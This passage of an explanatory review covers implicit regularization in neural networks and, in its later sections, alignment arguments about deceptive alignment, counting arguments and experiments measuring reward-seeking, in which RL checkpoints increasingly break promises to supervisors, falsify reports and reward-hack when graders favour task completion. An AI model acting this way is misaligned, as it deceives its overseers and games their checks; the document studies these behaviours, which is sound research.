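| SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 22.8 | 26.5 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 9.7 | 23.8 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, strong ℓ2 penalty | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 1.6 | 4.3 |

A standard recipe with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and data augmentation reduced the difference to 0.0 points at batch size 128 and reached 94.2 percent accuracy. The initial scale helps little in predicting test accuracy for a recipe like this, but it is essential for slow SGD without a penalty.

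Das and colleagues relate these results to the two-weight model. The model's imbalance shrinks at a rate proportional to η² divided by the batch size under batch noise, η times the penalty strength under an ℓ2 penalty, and η under Adam. Summed over training, the batch-noise term is only 0.0007 for slow SGD at batch size 128, and 0.012 after 5,000 epochs. At batch size 16 and learning rate 0.01 it reaches 4.7, and the starting point matters much less. This explains why extra epochs helped so little, though the formulas are only a guide and have not been proved for these networks.

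The networks also use batch normalization, which rescales the activations within each batch. Multiplying the weights of a normalized layer by ten leaves its output essentially unchanged but makes its gradient ten times smaller. Some of the effect of the initial scale may therefore come from the step size relative to the weights. Two networks with the same accuracy can make different mistakes, so a difference of 0.0 points doesn't mean that training always finds the same function.

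### Differences between language-model runs

For language models, researchers mostly vary the random seed, which can set the initial weights, the order of the data or both. *Signal and Noise* (2025) defines the effect of each separately, as the standard deviation of final scores when only that one changes. Scores also fluctuate within a run, so the paper averages them over each run's last few checkpoints.

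*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports such a comparison for models with 300 million parameters trained on 200 million tokens, with five runs per condition. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the initialization changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed and 0.0082 when both did. Estimates from five runs are uncertain by roughly a third, so these differences are too small to rank the conditions. But either source alone produced about as much variation as both together.

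Runs with similar losses can learn different functions. In the same experiments, averaging the predictions of several runs lowered the loss, which would not happen if the models were identical. Either source of randomness alone provided most of this benefit.

Benchmark scores often vary more visibly than the loss does. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) describes 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens with eight random seeds. Their accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly, even when the data order was fixed and only the initialization changed. Perplexity on Wikipedia text and accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, were relatively stable.

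The size of the variation depends on what one measures. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three baseline runs that differed in initialization and data order had average benchmark scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, but their scores on a grammar test differed by up to 1.6 points. That was enough to change the apparent effect of the method under study from −0.3 to +0.9. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports standard deviations between training seeds of 0.03 to 0.56 points on its main benchmarks, for models with 1.34 and 3.33 billion parameters.

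Fine-tuning results can vary more. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compared runs with the same data, settings and number of steps, in which the seed changed only the data order and the initial values of the small added matrices being trained. Scores varied between runs by about twice the sampling error of the 1,000-question test, which was 3.4 points either way.

Coarser features of training are more stable. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tracked which kinds of text contributed most and least to learning in models with 160 and 410 million parameters. The broad pattern over time was similar across seeds, apart from one anomalous run that the analysis excluded. It also held when only the initialization or only the data order changed, though one run with a different data order deviated somewhat more.

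None of this directly tests a regularizer over the zero-loss set, because language models normally finish pretraining with a loss well above zero. Some of the variation may therefore reflect how far each run reduced the loss, as well as which of several equally good solutions it was approaching.

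## Can the regularizer be measured instead of derived?

No one has derived a regularizer of the kind just described for image classifiers or language models. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating one from the training run. Its method, gradient matching, searches a family of candidate penalties for the one whose gradient best explains where the weights ended up or how they moved. The method can recover penalties of known strength, but it has nothing left to match once a model fits its data exactly, which is the case the impossibility theorems concern.

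### Matching gradients

Suppose that training stops at weights w where the loss gradient is not zero. If w also minimizes L + R for some penalty R, the two gradients must cancel there:

−∇L(w) = ∇R(w).

The left side can be computed. If R belongs to a family with unknown coefficients, such as (λ/2)‖w‖² with unknown λ, we can choose the coefficients that minimize the squared difference between the two sides. Each weight gives one equation, so a single trained model with p weights can determine at most p coefficients.

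Ridge regression is the simplest case. Training on the earlier single example, with input (1, 2) and label 5, under the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² with λ = 1 gives w = (0.83, 1.67), which predicts 4.17. The negative loss gradient is the remaining error, 0.83, times the input, which is also (0.83, 1.67). Since this equals w, both equations give λ = 1, the strength used in training.

Gradient matching can also use individual updates. If an optimizer with step size η moves as though it were descending L + R, its update is Δw = −η(∇L + ∇R), and so

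−Δw/η − ∇L(w) = ∇R(w).

With random batches, for example, the left side is the batch gradient minus the full gradient. Every step adds more equations, and the coefficients may change over time.

To judge the fit, Rudoler and colleagues use the score

1 − ‖∇L + ∇R‖² / ‖∇L‖².

A score of 1 means the fitted penalty accounts for the whole leftover gradient, and 0 means it does no better than no penalty.

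For the ridge family, the best λ is −⟨∇L, w⟩/‖w‖². This is also the rate at which log ‖w‖ would grow if gradient flow on the unpenalized loss continued from w. A positive estimate can therefore mean that something limited the growth of the weights, or only that training had not finished. Rudoler and colleagues give the same warning about endpoints that are still moving.

### Known penalties and early stopping

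As a first check, they trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 200 units under a mixture of ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties, using 36 combinations of strengths and ten random data sets for each. The estimates were accurate for intermediate strengths. Very weak penalties left too little signal, while strong ones pushed many weights close to zero, where smoothing the ℓ1 penalty made it hard to distinguish from the ℓ2 penalty. The smoothing was necessary because recovery failed without it.

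Early stopping is a harder test because the loss contains no penalty. In linear regression from zero, a formula by Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani gives the explicit penalty whose minimizer is the stopped solution. Along a direction in which the squared loss has curvature s, its strength after t steps is s/((1 − ηs)^(−t) − 1). On the single example above, s is 5, and gradient matching agrees with the formula at every step:

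| Steps of size 0.1 | Weights | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 1) | 5 |
| 2 | (0.75, 1.5) | 1.67 |
| 3 | (0.875, 1.75) | 0.71 |
| 10 | (0.999, 1.998) | 0.005 |
| Limit | (1, 2) | 0 |

Rudoler and colleagues stopped gradient descent after 500 steps on regressions with 1,000 examples and 10 coefficients. The predicted penalty for these regressions is a symmetric 10-by-10 matrix with 55 independent entries, but one run gives only 10 equations. They recovered the matrix exactly by combining ten runs with the same inputs but different true coefficients. From one run, they could fit only a diagonal matrix, which differed from the predicted one. Training to convergence with this diagonal penalty still gave exactly the same weights as early stopping.

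Rudoler and colleagues also estimated a known effect of finite steps. Barrett and Dherin had shown that gradient descent with step size η stays close to gradient flow on the loss plus (η/4)‖∇L‖². Rudoler and colleagues compared their estimates with the coefficient η/4 for tanh networks of six widths and seven step sizes. They treat the comparison as a calibration of their method, since the formula holds to leading order for any smooth loss. The penalty is zero at every zero-loss point, so its value cannot rank those points.

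### Dropout and the retraining test

Dropout sets a random subset of a network's hidden activations to zero at each training step. For linear models, theorists have related dropout to an ℓ2 penalty that adapts to the data. Rudoler and colleagues trained 480 classifiers on MNIST, with two depths, three widths, eight dropout rates and ten seeds, and fitted a single ridge coefficient to each. The estimated coefficient rose with the dropout rate in every architecture, most clearly in narrow networks.

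The trend in the ridge estimates is more informative than their sign. In a ReLU network without biases that classifies every training example correctly, scaling up the weights lowers the cross-entropy loss, so the ridge estimate is positive even without dropout. The tested networks have biases, so this argument applies only roughly. The group did not subtract the zero-dropout estimates, and it acknowledges that unfinished optimization may contribute to them.

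To find out whether the fitted penalty could replace dropout, they took ten networks trained with a dropout rate of 0.3 and retrained each from its original starting weights, without dropout but with its own estimated penalty:

| Training | Median test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Dropout | 98.345% |
| Neither dropout nor penalty | 97.86% |
| Fitted ridge penalty | 97.85% |

The fitted ridge penalty did worse than dropout for all ten seeds, and the networks trained with it disagreed with the dropout networks on a median of 1.655 percent of test images. All the networks fitted every training example. The fitted coefficients were about one billionth, so even for weights with a squared norm of 1,000, the penalty would add about a millionth to the loss. The score for the gradient fit was also low. A ridge penalty can thus track how dropout's effect varies between settings without reproducing that effect.

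An earlier replacement succeeded with a richer description. Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, derived a penalty that depends on the training inputs, through the hidden activations and the sensitivity of the outputs to them. They also derived a noise term to add to the updates. They tested both on LSTMs, an older type of language model, using the Penn Treebank. The measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better:

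| Training | Best validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| Tuned ℓ2 penalty | 112.04 |
| Derived penalty | 84.52 |
| Derived penalty and noise | 72.99 |
| Dropout | 73.76 |

No choice of λ made the squared norm competitive, and even the better penalty needed the noise. For a Transformer trained on the much larger WikiText-103, the noise no longer helped, and the penalty alone reached a perplexity of 24.12, compared with 23.39 for dropout and 29.45 for no regularization. Wei and colleagues compared only perplexities, so their results don't show whether the replacement for dropout found the same function.

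### What leaves no signal

The main limitation, shown in the last row of the early-stopping table, is that every candidate penalty with a nonzero gradient gets a coefficient of 0 at any zero-loss point, whether or not training tends to produce small values of it. In that row, gradient descent from zero has reached the least-norm solution, (1, 2), but the loss gradient there is zero, so the estimated λ is 0 and the score is zero divided by zero. The estimate is also 0 at (1.8, 1.6), where gradient descent ends if it starts from (1, 0). The ReLU neuron's endpoints, (5, −1, 0) and (5, −1, −0.209), both have zero gradient too.

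Matching updates does not help measure the regularizer, because full-batch gradient descent moves by exactly −η∇L, which makes the left side of the update equation zero at every step. Comparing each step with gradient flow instead, as in the step-size experiment, gives a nonzero difference, but it measures only the effect of finite steps. The difference is zero for gradient flow itself, which is what the theorems of Razin and Cohen and of Vardi and Shamir describe.

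This limitation follows from the method's equations, and Rudoler and colleagues mention parts of it. They note that full-batch gradient descent would leave no residual when compared with its own gradient, and they advise treating the score as undefined when the loss gradient is zero. They do not connect these remarks to the choice between zero-loss solutions, and they cite neither of the two 2020 papers with the counterexamples. They say the method suits components that can be removed from training, such as dropout, but the preference in the counterexamples comes from following the gradient, which training requires.

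The preference can be read off the gradient just before it vanishes when there is a single training example, since the score in the table is 1 at every finite step, but this can fail with two examples. For inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0) with labels 1 and 2, gradient flow from zero ends at the least-norm solution, (1, 1, 0), but fits the second example much faster than the first. Late in training, nearly all of the remaining gradient lies along the first coordinate, while the gradient of the squared norm is almost equal in the first two. The score for a ridge penalty therefore tends to 0.5, although the endpoint minimizes the norm exactly.

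There is more to measure with classification losses, because their gradient never reaches zero at finite weights. In the earlier example with inputs (1, 2) and (3, 3), the leftover gradient at w = (2, 4) is almost exactly parallel to w. The ridge score is above 0.999, but the estimated λ is only about 0.00002 and shrinks as training continues. The score therefore detects a norm preference that would seem almost absent if we looked only at λ.

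### Candidates and new data sets

A perfect score doesn't identify the penalty either. In the ridge example with λ = 1, the penalty 0.1·(w₁ + 2·w₂)² has the same gradient at the solution as the ridge penalty, so it fits equally well. But it depends only on the model's prediction for the training input, so every point on the line w₁ + 2·w₂ = 4.17 minimizes the loss plus this penalty. Retraining with it from a new start generally leads to different weights, while retraining with the ridge penalty always returns to (0.83, 1.67). Rudoler and colleagues prove that retraining recovers the original weights if the penalized loss is strongly convex. If the penalized loss only curves upwards in every direction at those weights, recovery is guaranteed only for a run that converges to a stationary point close enough to them.

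The same ambiguity arises in inverse optimization, which infers an objective from decisions assumed to be optimal. According to *Uniqueness and reconstruction of reciprocal constitutive generators from equilibrium response maps* (2026), inverse optimization typically yields a set of consistent objectives, and the analyst selects one by choosing a normalization or hypothesis class.

The two penalties in the ridge example have parallel gradients, so an analyst who fits both at once cannot separate their coefficients, however precise the measurements are. Nearly parallel gradients make the estimates unstable. Rudoler and colleagues prove an error bound that grows like the square root of the number of candidates divided by an effective number of weights, and it grows further as the candidates' gradients become more alike. More runs help only if they end at sufficiently different weights. When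 they resampled one regression data set instead of generating new ones, the estimated matrix was worse than an estimate of zero unless the labels were quite noisy.

A regularizer also has to work on data sets other than the one used to fit it. The early-stopping penalty partly does, because it depends on the inputs and the number of steps but not on the labels. One matrix worked for all ten runs with shared inputs, but new inputs require a new matrix. For dropout, each network received its own coefficient, and all the networks were trained on MNIST. A direct test would fit the penalty on some data sets, fix it, and retrain without dropout on others. Rudoler and colleagues did not run this test, and they leave transfer between architectures to future work.

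### Testing norms directly

Another approach is to measure the norm of trained networks and see whether training could have made it smaller. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) argues that once a network trained with weight decay has memorized its data, it moves along the zero-loss set in the direction that lowers the norm fastest. Its simplest example is a linear model with three weights, one input (1, 1, 1) and label 3. From every starting point, training first reached the zero-loss plane and then moved towards the least-norm solution, (1, 1, 1). Without weight decay, it would have stopped at the zero-loss point nearest to where it started, so the norm minimization in this account comes from weight decay, which is an explicit penalty.

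In *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025), Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues measured how the final norm depends on the step size η. They trained networks by full-batch gradient descent to a fixed loss, mostly on 5,000 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10, and also varied the architecture, activation and loss function. They compared the norm with the sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss at the final weights. Below a critical step size, both were nearly constant. Above it, the sharpness fell roughly as 2/η while the norm tended to rise. This pattern held for the ℓ1, ℓ2 and nuclear norms.

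A norm that describes gradient flow can describe gradient descent badly at a larger step size, because gradient descent with step size η can generally converge only where the sharpness is at most 2/η. With coefficients wᵢ = uᵢ² on the line w₁ + 2·w₂ = 5, the sharpness at a solution is 4(w₁ + 4·w₂), which is 40 at the least-ℓ1 solution (0, 2.5) and 20 at (5, 0). A step size of 0.08 allows a sharpness of at most 25, so if gradient descent converges, w₂ is at most 0.625 and the ℓ1 norm is at least 4.375, compared with a minimum of 2.5.

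Small steps produced the solutions with the lowest norms but never the lowest test error. An intermediate step size gave the lowest test error in some settings, and a large one did in others. Matveev and colleagues compared runs only with one another and did not compute the smallest norm that would fit the data, so their results cannot show whether training with small steps minimizes any of these norms.

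Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space*, suggest measuring the learned function instead of the weights. They count the connected regions of input space that receive the same predicted label. Rescaling the weights without changing the function does not change this count. Lower counts correlated with better generalization, and larger learning rates and smaller batches led to lower counts. These correlations make the count a useful description of trained networks, but they do not establish that training minimizes it among the functions that fit the data.

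## What follows for alignment arguments that assume a simplicity prior?

Some arguments about AI safety assume that training is biased toward simple solutions and use this to predict an advanced system's goals. No one has derived or measured the implicit regularizer they rely on. Any such bias matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, because two systems can behave identically in training and differently afterwards, much as two zero-loss solutions can agree only on the training data.

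### From simplicity to motives

Hubinger (2022) makes an influential version of the argument in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. A deceptively aligned model has a goal its developers did not intend, and it performs well in training so that it can pursue that goal later. A robustly aligned model performs equally well because it has the intended goal. Since both behave the same way in training, Hubinger asks which one training's inductive bias favours. Alignment researchers usually use "inductive bias" for what earlier sections called implicit regularization.

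At its simplest, the argument runs as follows:

1. Among the policies that score well, training selects the simplest. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions.)
2. Deceptively aligned policies are simpler than robustly aligned ones.
3. Therefore training produces deceptively aligned policies.

The usual argument for step 2 is that any capable model must know what its developers want, but an aligned model also needs a goal that matches or refers to this complicated target. A deceptive model can have almost any goal, including a very simple one, and work out that behaving well serves it for now. Critics answer that the deceptive model must also represent the training objective and connect it to its plans, so it may be little or no simpler than the aligned one. Someone who thinks honest policies are simpler can accept step 1, reverse step 2 and reach a reassuring conclusion.

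Both versions need a ranking of policies that stays the same for every training set, and a result that doesn't depend on the path. They also need a measure of simplicity that is known in advance, since otherwise nobody can check step 2. Each of these holds in some of the models discussed earlier and fails in others:

| Premise | Where it holds | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking for every data set | Linear regression from zero | A single ReLU neuron |
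| The path does not matter | Commuting parametrizations, for a given start | Matrix factorization with measurements that do not commute |
| The measure is known in advance | Linear regression, diagonal networks | Large image classifiers and language models |

### Simplicity in which language?

The standard formal measure of a policy's simplicity is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. If that program is k bits long, a simplicity prior gives the policy a weight of about 2^(−k). If the deceptive policy's shortest program is 15 bits shorter than the aligned policy's, the prior favours the deceptive policy by 32,768 to 1.

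However, the length depends on the programming language. Translating between two languages changes every length by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can easily be larger than 15, so the choice of language can determine whether the deceptive or the aligned policy is shorter. Nobody knows which language to use for a neural network. If the estimate of 15 bits could be wrong by 20 bits in either direction, the odds could be anywhere from 32 to 1 against the deceptive policy to 34 billion to 1 in its favour.

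Simplicity may also compete with other preferences. *Distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment*, a summary of Hubinger's argument, describes deceptive models as simpler than aligned ones but slower, because they need more computation. If training favours both short descriptions and fast computation, whether it favours deceptive models over aligned ones depends on the relative strength of the two preferences.

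### High and low path dependence

Hubinger does not treat the simplicity prior as established. In the talk, Hubinger stresses how little anyone knows about inductive biases and therefore considers two cases. If path dependence is low, similar training processes converge to essentially the same simple solution, whatever happens early in training. If it is high, separate runs can produce very different models. Hubinger describes these cases as the ends of a continuum and leans slightly towards low path dependence.

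In the high case, the outcome depends on how many changes each kind of model requires and how much each change improves performance. Suppose a model first acquires crude goals that happen to go with good scores, and later learns how its developers are training it. Gradient descent could then replace those goals with the intended ones, or it could extend them into the long term, which would give the model its own reason to score well. Hubinger considers the second change easier, and *Distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment* adds that steps in this direction greatly improve performance.

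Refuting the simplicity prior would therefore not refute Hubinger's conclusion, which has separate support in the high path-dependence case. But that support depends on claims about the training path that are hard to check. In matrix factorization, predicting which component grows first took exact equations, a small initialization and a gap between eigenvalues, and there are no comparable equations for a language model's goals.

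Hubinger's evidence for low path dependence includes grokking, in which a network first memorizes its examples and much later finds the exact rule. But in Yunis's experiments on modular addition, a network trained on 30 percent of the data grokked only under strong weight decay, so its late convergence depended on an explicit penalty. Hubinger also cites work by Mingard and colleagues, who found that gradient descent and random draws of weights that fit the data produce a given function with similar probability. How closely the two agree can depend on the network's width and depth, as the theorems on random fitting showed.

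On the other side, Hubinger cites copies of BERT, an older language model, that were fine-tuned on the same data and generalized very differently. This evidence is relevant because it concerns behaviour away from the training examples. Hubinger's other example is reinforcement learning, where runs with the same set-up sometimes learn the task and sometimes fail. A failed run scores worse, so it doesn't show which of several equally good solutions training reaches.

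In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Hebbar and Hubinger (2022) define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of training. They argue that if path dependence is high, interventions early in training can strongly shape the final model, and a theory of inductive bias has to cover the order in which the model learns features.

Repeating a run with new random seeds can miss this sensitivity. In the diagonal network described earlier, runs with small starting weights all end near the least-ℓ1 solution, and runs with large ones all end near the least-ℓ2 solution. Someone who changed the seed but not the scale would conclude that the starting weights hardly matter. In other set-ups, changing the seed is enough to change the result. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) let a small chat model choose its own rewards and got a somewhat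 different persona from each of 60 seeds.

### Counting policies

A related argument is based on the number of policies rather than their length. Very many goals would give a model a reason to behave well in training, but its developers intended only a few of them. If training picks more or less at random among models that score well, it will probably pick one with an unintended goal.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in 2024 that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks will always overfit. For example, if a function assigns 0 or 1 to each of the 1,024 strings of ten bits, and its values are known for 500 of them, 2⁵²⁴ functions fit those values. Fewer than one in 10⁸⁰ of these functions is right on at least 90 percent of the other strings. Yet networks often predict new examples well. Training clearly doesn't choose among functions with equal probability, so counting them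 is little help in predicting which one it will find.

A common reply is to count programs or weight settings instead of functions. Simple functions then count for more, because more programs or weight settings compute them. This avoids the prediction of overfitting, but it turns the counting argument back into a simplicity argument, which still requires a measure, and for deep linear networks two natural volumes favoured opposite kinds of matrices. The reply also assumes that training reaches functions roughly in proportion to their share of the chosen measure.

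The objection removes one reason to expect models with unintended goals, but it doesn't show that such models are rare. Estimates of the risk can differ widely. In *A dialogue on deceptive alignment risks*, the sceptic puts the probability of deceptive alignment between 0.1 and 1 percent, and the advocate puts it at 40 percent.

### How good does an approximation have to be?

The impossibility theorems for the ReLU neuron and matrix factorization apply to exact objectives in small models. An alignment argument may need only the weaker claim that training usually favours simpler policies, and the theorems don't rule that out. Some of the results support it, such as the finding that small initializations tend to lead to low-rank solutions and the factor-of-2 bound for a single neuron.

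The aligned and deceptive models in these arguments share their knowledge of the world and almost all of their skills, so their policies are nearly the same. If each takes about a million bits to describe, a difference of 15 bits is 0.0015 percent of the total. A rule that training finds a policy within one percent of the minimum length would be a remarkable discovery about neural networks, but both policies could satisfy it.

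In the three-example problem, training brought the ReLU neuron to within 0.1 percent of the minimum norm, but the neuron's output on a new input still differed from that of the minimum-norm neuron. Neither the training data nor a nearly correct regularizer determines that output. Safety arguments are mostly about situations like this, which training did not cover.

Reassuring arguments have the same weakness. The fact that networks generalize well doesn't show that training favours the goal their developers had in mind, because policies that agree on all examples of the usual kind are equally accurate on them. A preference for simplicity strong enough to explain low test error could still be too coarse to distinguish an honest policy from a deceptive one.

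The theorems undermine the default assumption that training has a fixed preference for simplicity. If that assumption fails for one neuron and three examples, anyone who relies on it for a large network needs to give evidence that it holds there. The theorems do not refute Hubinger's argument for language models, because they assume a fixed data set and usually a loss that reaches zero, and language models normally finish pretraining with a loss well above zero.

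Newer arguments rely less on a simplicity prior. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* predicts a model's motivations from whether patterns of thought cause behaviour that gets them selected in training, and from implicit priors over those patterns. Such priors can reflect habits from pretraining as well as a preference for simplicity.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* applies this kind of reasoning to models that pursue reward itself. It treats reward-seeking as one of several simple motivations that all do as well as possible under selection, and it finds no strong reason to single out reward. It also calls it far from certain that any of these motivations will arise, since some training techniques could make aligned motivations score almost as well. Several motivations can therefore tie or nearly tie on score, so which one arises depends on the prior and the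 path training takes.

### Testing what reinforcement learning selects

Language models now undergo a lot of reinforcement learning after pretraining. The model produces answers, an automated grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model's behaviour determines which answers the grader scores, so an early difference between two runs also changes their later training data.

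Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, asked whether such training makes models pursue the grader's approval. They define reward-seeking as how much a model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A reward-seeker and a model that does what its developers intend behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so the researchers changed the models' beliefs to make the two kinds of model act differently.

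Researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers a certain coding style and users who prefer the alternative. For the other copy, they swapped the preferences. If the two copies then write code in different styles, the difference shows whose preference the model follows. Documents that described only the grader's preference did not work, because models inferred that others wanted the same thing.

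As a check, the group trained three models to please a known party (the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership). The method identified the right party in nearly every comparison. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations.

The main experiment used four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models favored the grader more strongly as the run went on. Their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on short Python tasks and on a task about keeping promises, but the evidence was mixed on two other evaluations.

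The group then changed the documents to be about honesty. In the test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and it could complete its task only by breaking the promise:

| Checkpoint | Broken promises if the grader rewards task completion | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from about 0.7 to about 4.2 in log-odds, the measure the group prefers. A second test, in which models could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern. Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the grading) was associated with a further increase. On one coding feature, a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained to reward-hack shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

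These results show a change in what the model responds to, but they do not identify an implicit regularizer. When a grader accepts flawed work, a reward-seeker can score higher than a model that does what its developers intend. Reinforcement learning would then favour the reward-seeker for its score, which would explain the trend without a hidden preference among equally good policies. The experiment also follows a single training run, so it can't show how much the outcome varies between runs.

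The trend is not universal. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, written as part of a course, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo differs from o3 in many ways, so the result doesn't contradict the o3 measurements, but it does count against the claim that reinforcement learning always turns models into reward-seekers.

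### An objective or a dynamic?

"Objective" has two meanings here. Højmark and colleagues study an objective that a model may have learned to pursue, whereas a regularizer describes which model training finds. Their experiment measures the first kind at several points in time, and the rise between those points is evidence about training dynamics.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The paper tests the framework on several training pipelines and models. The measurements are meant to give researchers a common basis for comparing and testing arguments about how traits spread, which have so far been mostly qualitative. The framework describes how the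 frequency of a trait changes, not which function the final model minimizes.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists use to relate a trait's change in frequency to its association with reproductive success. In a simple case, let a fraction p of a model's answers have some trait, and let those answers earn d more reward on average than the rest. If training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then

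dp/dt = p(1 − p)·d.

With d = 0.3, the trait spreads at a rate of 0.027 when 10 percent of answers have it, at 0.075 when half do, and not at all when none do. While the share p is small, it grows in proportion to its size, as a singular value does in a two-layer factorization. The trait need not cause the higher reward. In the paper's experiment with a small tabular policy, the reward depended only on the quality of an action, but a trait correlated with high quality spread, and a trait correlated with low quality declined.

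How common a trait is at the start therefore matters, but other features of training can outweigh it. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very unlikely and still dominate after training if the training environments are diverse enough. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses another toy model to illustrate "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the starting model strongly shapes the result.

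A policy with three possible answers shows how this works when two of them are equally good. Suppose that the first two answers earn a reward of 1 and the third earns 0, and that their starting probabilities are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. The policy stores one adjustable score θ for each answer, and each answer's probability is proportional to e^θ. Gradient flow on the average reward then gives

dθ₁/dt = p₁p₃ and dθ₂/dt = p₂p₃,

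so the likelier of the two good answers gains faster. By the time the average reward reaches 0.99, their probabilities are about 0.925 and 0.065. The first answer began twice as likely as the second and is now 14 times as likely, although the grader never preferred it. If training instead multiplied each probability by a factor that depends only on the reward, the ratio would stay at 2.

In the limit, gradient flow on the scores selects whichever of the best answers was most likely at the start. This small policy therefore has an exact regularizer, but its ranking of answers comes from the starting model and does not necessarily favour simple ones. The formula relies on each answer having its own score. In a language model, answers share weights, so raising one answer's probability also changes the probabilities of others.
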